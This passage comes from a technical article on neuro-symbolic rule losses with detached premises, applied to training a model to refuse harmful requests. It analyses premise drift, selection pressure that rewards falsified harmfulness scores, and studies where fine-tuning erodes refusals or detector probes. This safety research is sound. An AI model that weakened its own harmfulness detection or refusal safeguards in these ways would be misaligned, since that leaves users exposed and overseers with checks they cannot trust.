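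Shen and colleagues prove that four image-generation methods with stop-gradients converge to the right answer, although none of their updates is the gradient of any smooth objective. The proofs assume a network of unlimited capacity and, for three of the methods, perfect earlier training. Their general theorem covers only squared-error losses in which the network is trained to match a detached target. In a rule loss, the detached value multiplies the error, so the theorem doesn't apply.

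### Reading loss curves and choosing checkpoints

The software still reports *a*(1 − *c*) as the rule loss, and developers will want to plot it, but it can now rise when training goes well. If the detector's score *a* on a group of harmful requests rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the shortfall 1 − *c* drops from 0.6 to 0.5, both have improved, yet the rule loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45. If the score then falls to 0.2 and the shortfall grows to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.16, although the model has become worse in both respects.

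Developers may save checkpoints (copies of the network at different stages of training) and keep the one with the lowest loss. Like choosing among finished runs, this can favour a false premise, even though detaching removes the gradient that would push the premise towards false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that detaching changes the updates but not the loss's global minima, in the case of a model that grades the steps of a solution and detaches the weights it gives them. Proofs about those minima don't establish that training will reach them.

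Self-supervised learning offers experimental evidence, because many of its methods train a network to predict its own detached output. Their loss also reaches zero if the network gives every input the same output, which is useless. *Bootstrap your own latent* introduced one of these methods in 2020 and conjectured that no loss existed for which its training was gradient descent. Ponce and colleagues later proved that, in general, neither stop-gradient nor moving-average training follows the gradient of any smooth function.

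They also trained video models for 300,000 steps. The objective reached its lowest value early, while the models' accuracy at recognising actions was still rising. Late in training, accuracy fell with the stop-gradient and levelled off with the moving average. The most accurate checkpoint therefore came after the one with the lowest loss and, with the stop-gradient, before the last one. *LeJEPA* (2025) also reports that the training losses of recent models of this family are a poor guide to later performance and may not fall steadily.

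A fixed target can make the loss informative again. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the moving-average copy in such a video model with a frozen network. The training loss then predicted accuracy almost linearly across checkpoints, with an R² of 0.951, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their frozen network was trained separately on a different task, so this isn't a direct test of a frozen copy, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a rule loss. But if a frozen copy supplies *a*, the rule loss is mathematically an ordinary loss with constant weights, so a lower value means a smaller weighted shortfall. With a hard gate, this holds only until a prediction crosses the cut-off, and with a periodically refreshed copy, only until the next refresh.

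Developers who have annotators' labels for some held-out requests can still use the detached prediction for training. They can then choose the checkpoint with the lowest average shortfall on the requests labelled harmful, and plot premise recall alongside that shortfall.

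## What a detached premise no longer learns

A stop-gradient at the premise prevents the rule loss from lowering true premises, but also false ones. How much this hurts learning depends on how often the premise update is correct, and in two early studies it was nearly always correct.

### The contrapositive

"If A then C" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not C then not A", because both rule out only the case where A is true and C is false. If all ravens are black, then a bird that isn't black isn't a raven. The premise update applies the contrapositive during training.

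Suppose annotators have labelled the colour of every bird in a set of photographs, but not the species. For a white gull, *c* is fixed at 0, so the rule loss *a*(1 − *c*) equals *a*. Ordinary training lowers *a* until the network stops classifying the gull as a raven. With the premise detached, the loss has no gradient, because the colour label is constant and the stop-gradient blocks the path through *a*. The rule therefore can't correct a network that mistakes white gulls for ravens.

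Detaching also makes the wording of a rule matter. In the contrapositive, the premise "not C" has truth value *u*, and the consequent "not A" falls short by *a*. The ordinary product loss is therefore *a·u* for both wordings. With a stop-gradient on whichever part comes first, the two wordings train different things:

| Wording | Detached loss | Effect of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| If A then C | stop_gradient(*a*) · *u* | Raises *c* with strength *a* |
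| If not C then not A | stop_gradient(*u*) · *a* | Lowers *a* with strength *u* |

The gradients of the two detached losses sum to the full gradient of *a·u*. A developer who detaches the premise in effect keeps one of two logically equivalent sentences and drops the other.

Under some fuzzy implications, a rule and its contrapositive are not equivalent even without a stop-gradient. At *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, the Reichenbach formula gives both a truth value of 0.44, but the Gödel formula gives 0.3 to the rule and 0.2 to its contrapositive. *A fuzzy take on the logical issues of statistical hypothesis testing* (2021) reaches a similar result for significance tests, which use an unlikely observation to infer that a hypothesis is false. When truth comes in degrees, that inference remains valid under the Łukasiewicz implication but not under Gödel's.

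### Why most premise updates are right

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel described the raven paradox. Seeing a black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, seeing a white shoe supports the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens. The two claims are equivalent, so the shoe should also support the claim that all ravens are black, which seems absurd to most people.

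Van Krieken and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the raven paradox, which is about evidence, has a counterpart in training. When a network reports a non-black raven, it may have got the colour wrong or mistaken something else for a raven, and the rule loss is the same in both cases. Usually it has made the second mistake, because things that are neither black nor ravens far outnumber ravens.

An invented example shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose a network sees 100,000 objects. It recognises every raven but also reports "raven" for 2% of everything else, and it misses the colour of 10% of black things. If the two kinds of error are independent, it reports 1,869 non-black ravens:

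| What the object really is | Number of objects | Reported as non-black ravens | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black raven | 500 | 50 | Raise "black" |
| Black but not a raven | 9,500 | 19 | Lower "raven" and raise "black" |
| Neither | 90,000 | 1,800 | Lower "raven" |

Lowering "raven" is right for 97% of these reports, but detaching the premise would leave the network with only the update that raises "black", which is right for 4%. However, the 50 reports for which lowering "raven" is wrong are all of real ravens, the only objects the rule is about.

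Rules about pairs of objects make the imbalance larger. In the picture of a chair and a cushion from the first section, the rule about parts of chairs applies to four ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself. Only one of these pairs is a chair and its part. With the probabilities that van Krieken and colleagues give for this picture, the consequent updates under the product loss have a total strength of 0.86, nearly all from the correct pair. The premise updates total 2.7 because the other three pairs also contribute. A picture with twenty objects has 400 pairs, and few of them would be a chair and its part.

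### Seven labelled pictures

In the 2019 study, Van Krieken and colleagues tested rules of this kind on photographs from the PASCAL-Part dataset. The network had to name the object in a marked box and decide whether the object in one box was part of the object in another. The researchers kept the labels for only 7 pictures and applied the rules to another 2,128 without labels. They limited the task to 11 related types of object and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data.

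As an earlier section mentioned, the average premise update was about 100 times as large as the average consequent update. To see what each contributed, the researchers divided the updates of each kind by their total and then gave the consequent updates a chosen share of the rule's weight:

| Training | Share for consequent updates | Precision on object types |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | – | 0.440 |
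| Ordinary rule loss | About 1% | 0.455 |
| Rebalanced | 0% | 0.454 |
| Rebalanced | 10% | 0.505 |
| Rebalanced | 25% | 0.517 |
| Rebalanced | 50% | 0.510 |
| Rebalanced | 75% | 0.496 |
| Rebalanced | 100% | 0.435 |

The 95% confidence intervals are all within 0.002 of these averages. Premise updates alone raised precision by 0.014, almost all of the benefit of the ordinary rule loss. Consequent updates alone made the network perform slightly worse than it did without rules. Putting a quarter of the weight on consequent updates raised precision by 0.077, far more than the two separate effects combined.

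This is probably because each kind of update improves the information the other uses. If the network stops mistaking tables for chairs, it also stops looking for cushions on tables. Van Krieken and colleagues checked the updates against the true labels of 2,000 pairs of boxes and found that the premise updates were nearly always correct. When they switched off the premise updates, the share of correct consequent updates became unstable during training, and validation accuracy fell when that share fell.

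They also found that, at many points in training, about half of the total strength of consequent updates went to correctly raising a consequent whose premise was false. For example, a network might mistake a sofa for a chair and still conclude correctly that the thing lying on it is a cushion. Detaching the premise still allows such inferences, and it removes the update that would correct the mistake about the sofa.

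The last row of the table only approximates detaching the premise. A stop-gradient removes the premise updates and leaves the consequent updates unchanged, at about a hundredth of the original correction. The 100% setting gives the consequent updates the entire weight of the rule, which resembles detaching the premise and then greatly increasing the weight on the rule loss to compensate. With the weight unchanged, the rules would probably have had little effect, leaving precision near 0.440.

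### The Gödel implication on digits

In a 2020 study, van Krieken and colleagues compared implications on handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images. Under one group of rules, two images of the same digit, such as two zeros, count as "same". Under a second group, if one image is a zero and the two are the same, the other is also a zero. A third rule made "same" symmetric, so if one image is the same as another, the reverse also holds.

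The comparison also included the Goguen implication, whose truth value is *c*/*a* when *a* is larger than *c*, and 1 otherwise.

| Implication | Accuracy | Share of updates on the consequent | Consequent updates that were right | Premise updates that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Reichenbach | 96.9% | 8% | 85% | 99% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1% | 10% | 88% | 97% |
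| Goguen | 94.0% | 86% | 1% | 97% |
| Gödel | 90.6% | 100% | 7% | – |
| No rules | 95.0% | – | – | – |

The percentages in the last three columns are weighted by the strength of each update. Gödel never lowers the premise, and the network trained with it did worse than the one trained without rules. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the derivatives of Łukasiewicz and Gödel differ only for the premise, and they take the 6.4-point gap between the two as a sign that training needs the premise derivative.

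That comparison is confounded because the researchers used the logarithmic loss, which divides every derivative by the rule's truth value. The Łukasiewicz implication raises the consequent with strength 1/(1 − *a* + *c*), and Gödel's raises it with strength 1/*c*. At *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, the strength is 1.1 for Łukasiewicz and 100 for Gödel. The Gödel network lost its premise updates and also received far stronger consequent updates, 93% of which were wrong. A detached Reichenbach loss would raise the consequent with a strength of only 0.11 at the same point, so Gödel's result is a poor guide to how detaching the premise would affect Reichenbach.

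The Goguen implication makes a better comparison. Like Gödel's, under the logarithm it raises the consequent with strength 1/*c* and switches off when *a* is no larger than *c*. The only difference is that it also lowers the premise, with strength 1/*a*. Goguen's accuracy was 3.4 points higher, which suggests that the premise updates were useful. But both networks did worse than the one without rules, so the premise updates mostly limited the damage from bad consequent updates. Some of that benefit may have come from lowering *a* until the rule stopped applying.

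The researchers repeated the comparison in a longer paper, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), with similar results: 96.0% for Łukasiewicz, 93.6% for Goguen, 90.5% for Gödel and 95.2% without rules. They also tried a version that used Gödel's operators throughout, with no logarithm and a tenth of the weight on the rules. Gödel's implication then reached 95.0%, only slightly below the result without rules. The loss in this version depends only on the least satisfied instance of each rule, so very few predictions receive any correction.

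More recent work has found the same weakness. *Time to Reason* (2026), which applies rules to sequences of observations, explains that Gödel's minimum and maximum send a gradient to only one observation in each sequence. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), multiplication generally did best among the fuzzy logics, while Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's operators had zero derivatives over whole ranges of values. These problems would remain even if the Gödel implication had a premise derivative, which is another reason not to judge detaching by its poor results.

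The 99% figure for Reichenbach should also be compared with chance. Two randomly chosen digits are both zeros only 1% of the time, so a method that always lowered that premise would be right 99% of the time. The longer paper counts premise updates as clearly better than chance only above 99%. A high share of right updates mainly reflects how rare true premises are, and it can occur even if training pushes every true premise toward false.

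Detaching a rule's premise could also remove some of what the network learns about digits. The rule that two zeros are the same digit mentions digits only in its premise, so its consequent update can't directly teach the network to recognise a zero. Used alone, the rule still raised digit accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6%, and 95% of its updates went to the premise. It is unclear how much of the gain came from those updates, because the rule that "same" works in both directions doesn't mention individual digits, yet it raised accuracy to 95.8% on its own, presumably through the layers that the two tasks share.

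### A 2026 test with the opposite result

Both van Krieken studies used small networks and few labels, and neither detached a premise while leaving everything else unchanged. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. They trained a network to read the state of simple grid games from images. For every cell, the network outputs a degree of truth for concepts such as "agent" and "wall". It gets no labels for these concepts, only a few yes-or-no labels for each whole game, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal.

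The rest of its knowledge comes from rules. Under one rule, if the agent moves right and is still in the same cell, the next cell to the right is a wall. Andreoni and colleagues detach the premises of such rules with a stop-gradient, because otherwise the network can satisfy the rules by predicting that no cell contains an agent. When they removed the stop-gradient, the network got stuck in poor local minima and learned the concepts badly. Removing a separate term that keeps the outputs from becoming too certain early in training had a similar effect. With both in place, the network recognised the concepts almost perfectly, even when trained on only 50 games in the simpler environment. Van Krieken is one of the paper's authors, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

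This rule describes the world as much as the rule about ravens does, and its contrapositive is just as valid. If the next cell isn't a wall, an agent that moved right can't still be where it was. Two features of the games may explain why the network could do without the premise update:

- **The consequent was uninformed.** Early in training the network doesn't know what a wall looks like, so a low value for "wall" is no reason to doubt the position of the agent.
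- **Other losses taught the premise.** The labels for whole games depend on where the agent is. Another rule says that an agent moving right into a cell without a wall will be in that cell at the next step. Training compares this prediction with what the network sees in the next image, and the gradient still reaches the "agent" outputs. Much of what the contrapositive would have taught is therefore available from a different rule.

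By contrast, the network had labels for only seven of the 2019 photographs, so the premise updates were one of its few ways to learn which objects were *not* chairs.

In the grid games, the network trained with a stop-gradient and Gödel's operators failed to learn the concepts at any training size, which Andreoni and colleagues attribute to sparse gradients. They use max(1 − *a*, *c*) for the implication, the formula that earlier sections called Kleene-Dienes. At *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, the maximum is 1 − *a*, which the stop-gradient turns into a constant. The rule then gives no gradient to either part, although it is far from satisfied. Detaching the premise in the product loss has this effect only when *a* is 0.

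### Rules about the world and rules about conduct

All the rules in these experiments describe birds, furniture, digits or the layout of a game, whereas the refusal rule prescribes what a model should do. This difference affects whether the premise update is a sound inference.

Modus tollens requires the rule to be true. If all ravens are black, a bird that isn't black can't be a raven, however badly the network has learned to recognise either. But "harmful requests get refused" is not yet true of a model in training. The model still answers some harmful requests, which is why its developers are training it on the rule. So we can't use the rule to conclude that a request was harmless because the model answered it.

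The rule is that if a request is harmful, the model *ought to* refuse it. The valid contrapositive is that if the model has no duty to refuse a request, the request isn't harmful. The rule loss, however, takes *c* from the probability that the model *does* refuse, so it updates the premise that the request is harmful based on what the model does, without accounting for what it should have done.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar contrast in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man bought the wrong things and can't fix that by crossing items off the list. A premise update on the refusal rule is like crossing items off the list, because it removes the mismatch by changing the account of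 the request.

The same words can express both kinds of rule. For example, a self-driving car could apply "if the light is red, the car stops" to the car ahead or to itself. If the car ahead drives through the junction, that is some evidence that the light isn't red, so it is reasonable to lower the network's score for "red light". If the self-driving car itself fails to brake, that is no reason to conclude that the light was green. A loss that uses the same formula for both cases would lower the score either way.

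A person can comply with a conditional duty by making its premise false, as an agent that lights no fires complies with the earlier rule about putting them out. A premise update on a fixed example is different because it changes only the network's report of whether the premise holds, which is like standing beside a fire and denying that it is burning. If a user has already sent a harmful request, training can change only whether the network reports it as harmful.

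### Mixed cases

The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a model's conduct can be evidence about a request even though the rule doesn't make it so. If the model has already learned from other training to refuse most harmful requests, a request it readily answers is more likely to be harmless.

Bayes' theorem shows how much such evidence is worth. Consider only the examples on which the network accepts the premise, and let *p* be the share of them whose premise really is true. Let *m* be the probability that the network misses the consequent when the premise is true, and *n* the probability that it gives a low consequent when the premise is false. Among the apparent violations, the premise is really true in a share of

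*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*n*).

This is also the share of these examples on which the premise update is wrong. The table applies the formula to four cases. The third uses the invented test of the refusal model from the measurement section, where the detector flagged 30 requests, 20 of them harmful. The fourth is the same model if later training made it answer everything.

| Case | *p* | *m* | *n* | Premise updates that are wrong |
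|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100,000 objects | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Unlabelled 6s that look like 9s | 1 | About 1 | – | 100% |
| Refusal model as tested | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Refusal model that answers everything | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

The second and third rows don't fit the simple distinction between descriptive and prescriptive rules. The rule about upside-down digits is descriptive, but every premise update on those images is wrong, because the network has never had a label for a 6 and its low *c* reflects ignorance. In the third row, three quarters of the premise updates are right even though the refusal rule is prescriptive, because the model's refusals contain information that the detector missed. A developer who detaches the premise there loses some useful corrections.

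Relying on those corrections is still risky. In the last row, *m* equals *n*, so the answers carry no information about the requests, and the update is wrong as often as the flagged requests are harmful. Yet the strength of the update, 1 − *c*, is highest there, because the model almost never refuses. The rule loss therefore pushes the harmfulness score down harder as the model's conduct gets worse. If the developers have harmfulness labels, they can use them to correct the detector's false alarms without making its scores depend on the model's behavior.

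Descriptive rules that have exceptions cause a different problem. Philosophers of language use sentences such as "if it rains, it won't rain heavily" to show that people don't always accept the contrapositive of a conditional they believe. Someone in a dry region might reasonably assert this sentence, but nobody would assert "if it rains heavily, it won't rain". Suppose developers gave the rule to a network that classifies weather photographs. On a picture of a downpour, "not heavy" would correctly be close to 0, so the premise update would lower "rain" at almost full strength, even though rain is most obvious in such a picture. A stop-gradient would prevent this, but the consequent update would still push "not heavy" up. Since both updates are wrong here, the developers should change the rule or give it less weight.

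A single sentence can also combine a description with a duty. "If a request asks for malware, company policy forbids answering it, so refuse" contains two rules. The first describes the policy. If annotators have established that the policy permits a request, the request isn't for malware, so the update to the premise is correct. The second rule is a duty to refuse what the policy forbids, and the model's failure to refuse isn't evidence of what the policy forbids. A network with separate outputs for the type of request, the policy's verdict and the refusal could keep the gradient at the premise of the first rule and detach the premise of the second. With only one output for "refuse", the loss can't distinguish a request that the policy permits from one that the model wrongly answered.

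## How a detached premise still shifts through shared layers

With the premise detached, the rule loss still trains the trunk through the consequent, and the premise detector uses the same trunk. In the refusal model, an update that makes refusal more likely can therefore also change the harmfulness score, a side effect called premise drift.

### One training step

A small model shows what decides the size and direction of the drift. Let the trunk be a single matrix *W*, which turns an input *x* into *h* = *Wx*. The detector has weights *w* and computes the premise logit *w·h*, the score that the sigmoid turns into *a*. The refusal head has weights *v* and computes the consequent logit *v·h*, which the sigmoid turns into *c*. One step on the detached rule loss then works as follows:

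1. The loss is *a*(1 − *c*) with *a* held constant, so its derivative with respect to the consequent logit is −*a·c*(1 − *c*).
2. The entry of *W* in row *i* and column *j* affects the consequent logit through *v*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. With learning rate η, descent adds η·*a·c*(1 − *c*)·*v*ᵢ*x*ⱼ to that entry.
3. For any input *x′*, this moves the trunk's output along *v*, by η·*a·c*(1 − *c*)·(*x·x′*) times *v*.
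4. The detector takes the dot product of that movement with *w*.

The premise logit at *x′* therefore changes by

η · *a·c*(1 − *c*) · (*w·v*) · (*x·x′*).

This expression is exact for a linear trunk. The first part measures how strongly the rule is training on *x*. The dot product *w·v* measures how far the two heads rely on the same features, and *x·x′* measures how similar the two inputs are. If *w·v* is zero, this step causes no drift.

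Deep networks follow a more general version of the formula. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) expresses the effect of training on one input on the prediction for another as a product of three factors. The middle factor, the empirical neural tangent kernel, consists of dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs on the two inputs. With a linear trunk, the dot product between the gradients of the premise logit at *x′* and the consequent logit at *x* is (*w·v*)(*x·x′*). In a deep network, it doesn't factor as neatly into a term for the heads and a term for the inputs, but it can still be positive or negative.

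### Several steps

Suppose the refusal model starts with *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3 on a harmful request, so *a·c*(1 − *c*) = 0.168. Let η = 1, *x·x* = 4 and *v·v* = 1. With *w·v* = 0.5, one step raises the premise logit by 0.336, from 1.386 to 1.722, and *a* rises to 0.85. With *w·v* = −0.5, the premise logit falls by the same amount and *a* drops to 0.74. The table continues both runs, with the heads fixed and only the trunk trained.

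| Step | *a*, with *w·v* = 0.5 | *c* | *a*, with *w·v* = −0.5 | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

After six steps of the second run, a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 no longer flags the request, although the rule loss never sent a gradient to *a*.

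As long as the heads stay fixed, the total change in the premise logit on this request is (*w·v*)/(*v·v*) times the total change in the consequent logit, so here it is half as large. The drift therefore depends on how much the model still has to learn about refusing. If the second run continued until *c* reached 0.99, *a* would fall to about 0.21.

Training the refusal head as well can change the outcome, because *v* then moves. If neither head has a bias, each step changes *w·v* by η·*a·c*(1 − *c*) times the premise logit. That logit is positive when *a* is above 0.5 and negative when *a* is below it, so training raises *w·v* on flagged requests and lowers it on the others. If *h·h* = 4 at the start, the second run reaches *w·v* = 0 after about three steps, with *a* at 0.70 and *c* already at 0.93, and *a* then starts to recover. Two heads that start with *w·v* = 0 can therefore still produce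 drift after the first step.

These steps are far larger than those of ordinary fine-tuning. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning. Where this holds, the sign of the first step reasonably predicts the direction of later drift.

### Inputs the rule never trained on

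The formula applies to every input, including those that never appear in training. For example, suppose *x·x′* = 2 for the harmful request in the table and a harmless question that sounds alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The question's premise logit then moves half as far as the request's. Over the six steps with *w·v* = 0.5, the question's harmfulness score would rise from 0.35 to 0.57, and the detector would start flagging it. With *w·v* = −0.5, the score of a second harmful request with the same *x·x′* would fall from 0.60 to 0.42, and the detector would miss it.

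If *x·x′* is negative, the direction reverses, so one training run can raise the premise on some requests and lower it on others. The premise hardly changes on inputs that have nothing in common with the training examples. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) had already described this unevenness in image classifiers and similar networks, where fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs.

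### Drift without any pressure to drift

The second run in the table looks like premise falsification, since a true premise starts at 0.80 and ends at 0.47. But with a detached premise, the reduction in the rule loss that comes from a lower *a* plays no part in the update, which a small change to the program makes plain:

```
loss = stop_gradient(a) * (1 - c) - 2 * stop_gradient(a)
```

The extra term raises the reported loss whenever *a* goes down, but it has no gradient, so it doesn't change the updates or the drift.

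The two effects also peak at different values of *c*. The direct premise update has strength 1 − *c*, so it is strongest when the consequent is completely false. Drift is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), which peaks at *c* = 0.5. At *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.02, a live premise would receive an update of strength 0.98, while the corresponding factor for drift is 0.016. Drift is therefore a small danger at the starting points where the ordinary product loss does most harm to a true premise, but it grows as the network learns the consequent, until *c* reaches 0.5.

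In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish removing the incentive for a behaviour from prohibiting it, because the behaviour may still occur incidentally without the incentive. A stop-gradient removes the incentive to lower *a* but does not prevent *a* from falling.

### How selection restores the pressure

Suppose the two runs in the table differ only in their random seeds, and a developer keeps the one with the lower rule loss. After six steps, the first run has a loss of 0.96 × 0.06, or about 0.060. The second has a loss of 0.47 × 0.11, or about 0.050, so the developer keeps it, even though it is worse at both recognising and refusing the harmful request. The same can happen when a developer uses the rule loss to choose a learning rate, a weight for the rule or the layer that the detector reads.

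Krueger and colleagues showed experimentally that selection can bring out an incentive that has little effect under gradient descent alone. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. However, if its second prediction exceeded 0.5, the first number became perfectly predictable on the next step. The learner could therefore sacrifice accuracy now to make its task easier later, but with ordinary gradient descent it almost never learned to do so.

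They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss function was unchanged, but with large populations the learners often did exploit the loophole. More frequent selection made this more common.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from a change it caused. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. For a rule loss, the simpler remedy is to compare the runs' shortfalls on requests labelled harmful, as already suggested for checkpoints. Here the two runs fall short by 0.06 and 0.11, so the developer keeps the first.

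### What drift does to the rule's own training

Even without selection, drift changes what the network learns from the rule, because *a* sets the strength of the consequent update. At the end of the second run, the rule trains refusal on the request at 0.47 of full strength, compared with 0.96 at the end of the first. With a hard gate at 0.5, it wouldn't train refusal on that request at all. The second harmful request's score fell from 0.60 to 0.42, so it loses 30% of its training signal before the rule is ever applied to it.

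Downward drift partly limits itself, since a lower *a* also makes each later step smaller. Upward drift reinforces itself when *w·v* is positive, because learning to refuse raises harmfulness scores, and higher scores make the rule train refusal more strongly. This is welcome on a harmful request. On the question about the Python process, however, the rule would begin teaching the model to refuse, which would raise the question's score further, and premise recall alone would not reveal this.

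### Probes on a model that has changed

The size of the drift in a real language model has to be measured. The experiments below measured what happens to a detector when training changes the layers beneath it, although that training didn't use rule losses. Many used linear probes, which are classifiers that, like the detector in the derivation, take a weighted sum of a model's internal activations.

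*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the most direct test. Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using prompts from XSTest, where harmless prompts deliberately use the same alarming words as harmful ones. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples.

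Tsatsos found that fine-tuning rotated the direction from the average representation of safe prompts to that of unsafe ones by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes separated the two kinds of prompt about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, started at about 0.9 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

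A probe registers only movement along its weights, just as the drift formula depends on *w·v*. Tsatsos calculated that if the rotation alone reduced the separation, the probes on the reasoning models would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in those models. They kept 88% to 98%, which is consistent with part of the rotation lying in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

However, AUC compares only the order of the scores. If fine-tuning raised every premise logit by 1, the AUC would stay the same, but every value of *a* in the rule loss would change. Tsatsos's results at a fixed threshold suggest a similar shift. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. So a detector can keep its ability to rank requests even as its scores become poor weights for a rule.

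Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained toxicity classifiers on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. But the noise was far larger than the roughly 2% of an embedding's length that they describe. Each embedding had a length of 1 and at least 896 coordinates, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.028 on each coordinate has a typical length of about 0.84. Sahoo and colleagues also caution that real updates may behave differently. Tsatsos's measurements on actual successors are better evidence about fine-tuning.

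The classifiers' accuracy dropped to about 52%, but their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with high confidence. A developer who monitored only the detector's confidence could therefore miss a complete failure.

### Where the detector reads

Where a detector reads activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes that read activations at the text transferred with little loss. At the last position before the model answers, even probes newly trained on the post-trained model did worse than those trained on the base model, on at least one set of texts in each of four of the six model families. If harmfulness behaves similarly, a detector that reads the user's request will drift less than one that reads the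 position where the refusal begins.

An experiment by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, supports this. They fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with other harmful requests, but a harmfulness score computed from activations at the end of the request barely changed. The fine-tuning trained the models' responses, as training a refusal rule would, but toward compliance rather than refusal.

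Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found the same separation after harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only 100 ordinary examples raised the share of harmful requests that chat models answered from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it, and the last layer had the largest effect on the outcome. A few safety examples restored the refusals. In a model like this, *c* is far more fragile than an *a* that reads from earlier layers.

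Some detectors are less durable. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, on 2,000 ordinary instructions. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 20 prompts and a search for key phrases. None of Granite Guardian's answers counted as compliant either, and its measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero. These results might point to a broken model or a numerical fault rather than a gradual loss of judgement. Still, the experiment suggests that a separate detector is stable only if nobody trains it on something else.

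How well a probe keeps working as the model trains also depends on the probe's design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict whether the model would succeed at a task. One design kept an AUC of about 0.75 up to the final checkpoint, while another's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

### Counter-measures and their costs

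Freezing only the detector's weights doesn't help, because the drift comes from the trunk. Four measures deal with it in different ways:

| Measure | Effect on drift | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector network | None can reach it from the rule loss | A second model to train and run |
| Frozen copy of trunk and detector | None on a given request | Extra memory and computation, and permanent errors |
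| Refitting the detector on labels | Corrects drift after it has happened | Labels, and repeated fitting |
| Penalty on changes in the detector's output | Reduces drift during training | Slower learning of the consequent |

The first two give the strongest guarantee. A separate network takes more compute to run than a detector inside the language model, which, as Zhao and colleagues point out, produces its result during the ordinary processing of the request. A frozen copy protects the rule's premise during training, but the developer has to decide what to deploy afterwards. If the developer deploys the live detector, its scores may have drifted even though the rule never used them.

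Refitting requires no new labels when the premise concerns the request, because an annotator's verdict on a request stays valid however the model changes. The developer only has to compute new activations for the same labelled requests. In Tsatsos's experiments, a probe trained on the successor had an AUC between 0.006 and 0.033 higher than the transferred probe. Adjusting only the threshold may recover much of the performance that matters, but the developer should do it on requests like those in the rule's training set. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set. Refitting can't undo the training that took place while the scores were wrong.

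The linear trunk gives a rough idea of how much a penalty slows learning. To rule out drift completely, an update has to leave out the part of *v* that lies along *w*. This slows the consequent logit's rise by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between *w* and *v*. The rule loses a quarter of its progress per step at a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, and 1% at 0.1. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.1 between the average directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2. Those directions come from different positions in the text and aren't trained heads, so the figure is only a rough indication that the slowdown could be small.

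Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested a penalty of this kind. They found the direction that separates malicious from benign instructions in a model's activations at the last position. Before training, they recorded each training example's projection onto that direction, and they then penalised any change in it. This is equivalent to penalising changes in the logit of a linear detector whose weights are that direction. Because they stored the starting projections, they didn't have to run the original model alongside the new one.

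They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue, and measured how often harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeeded:

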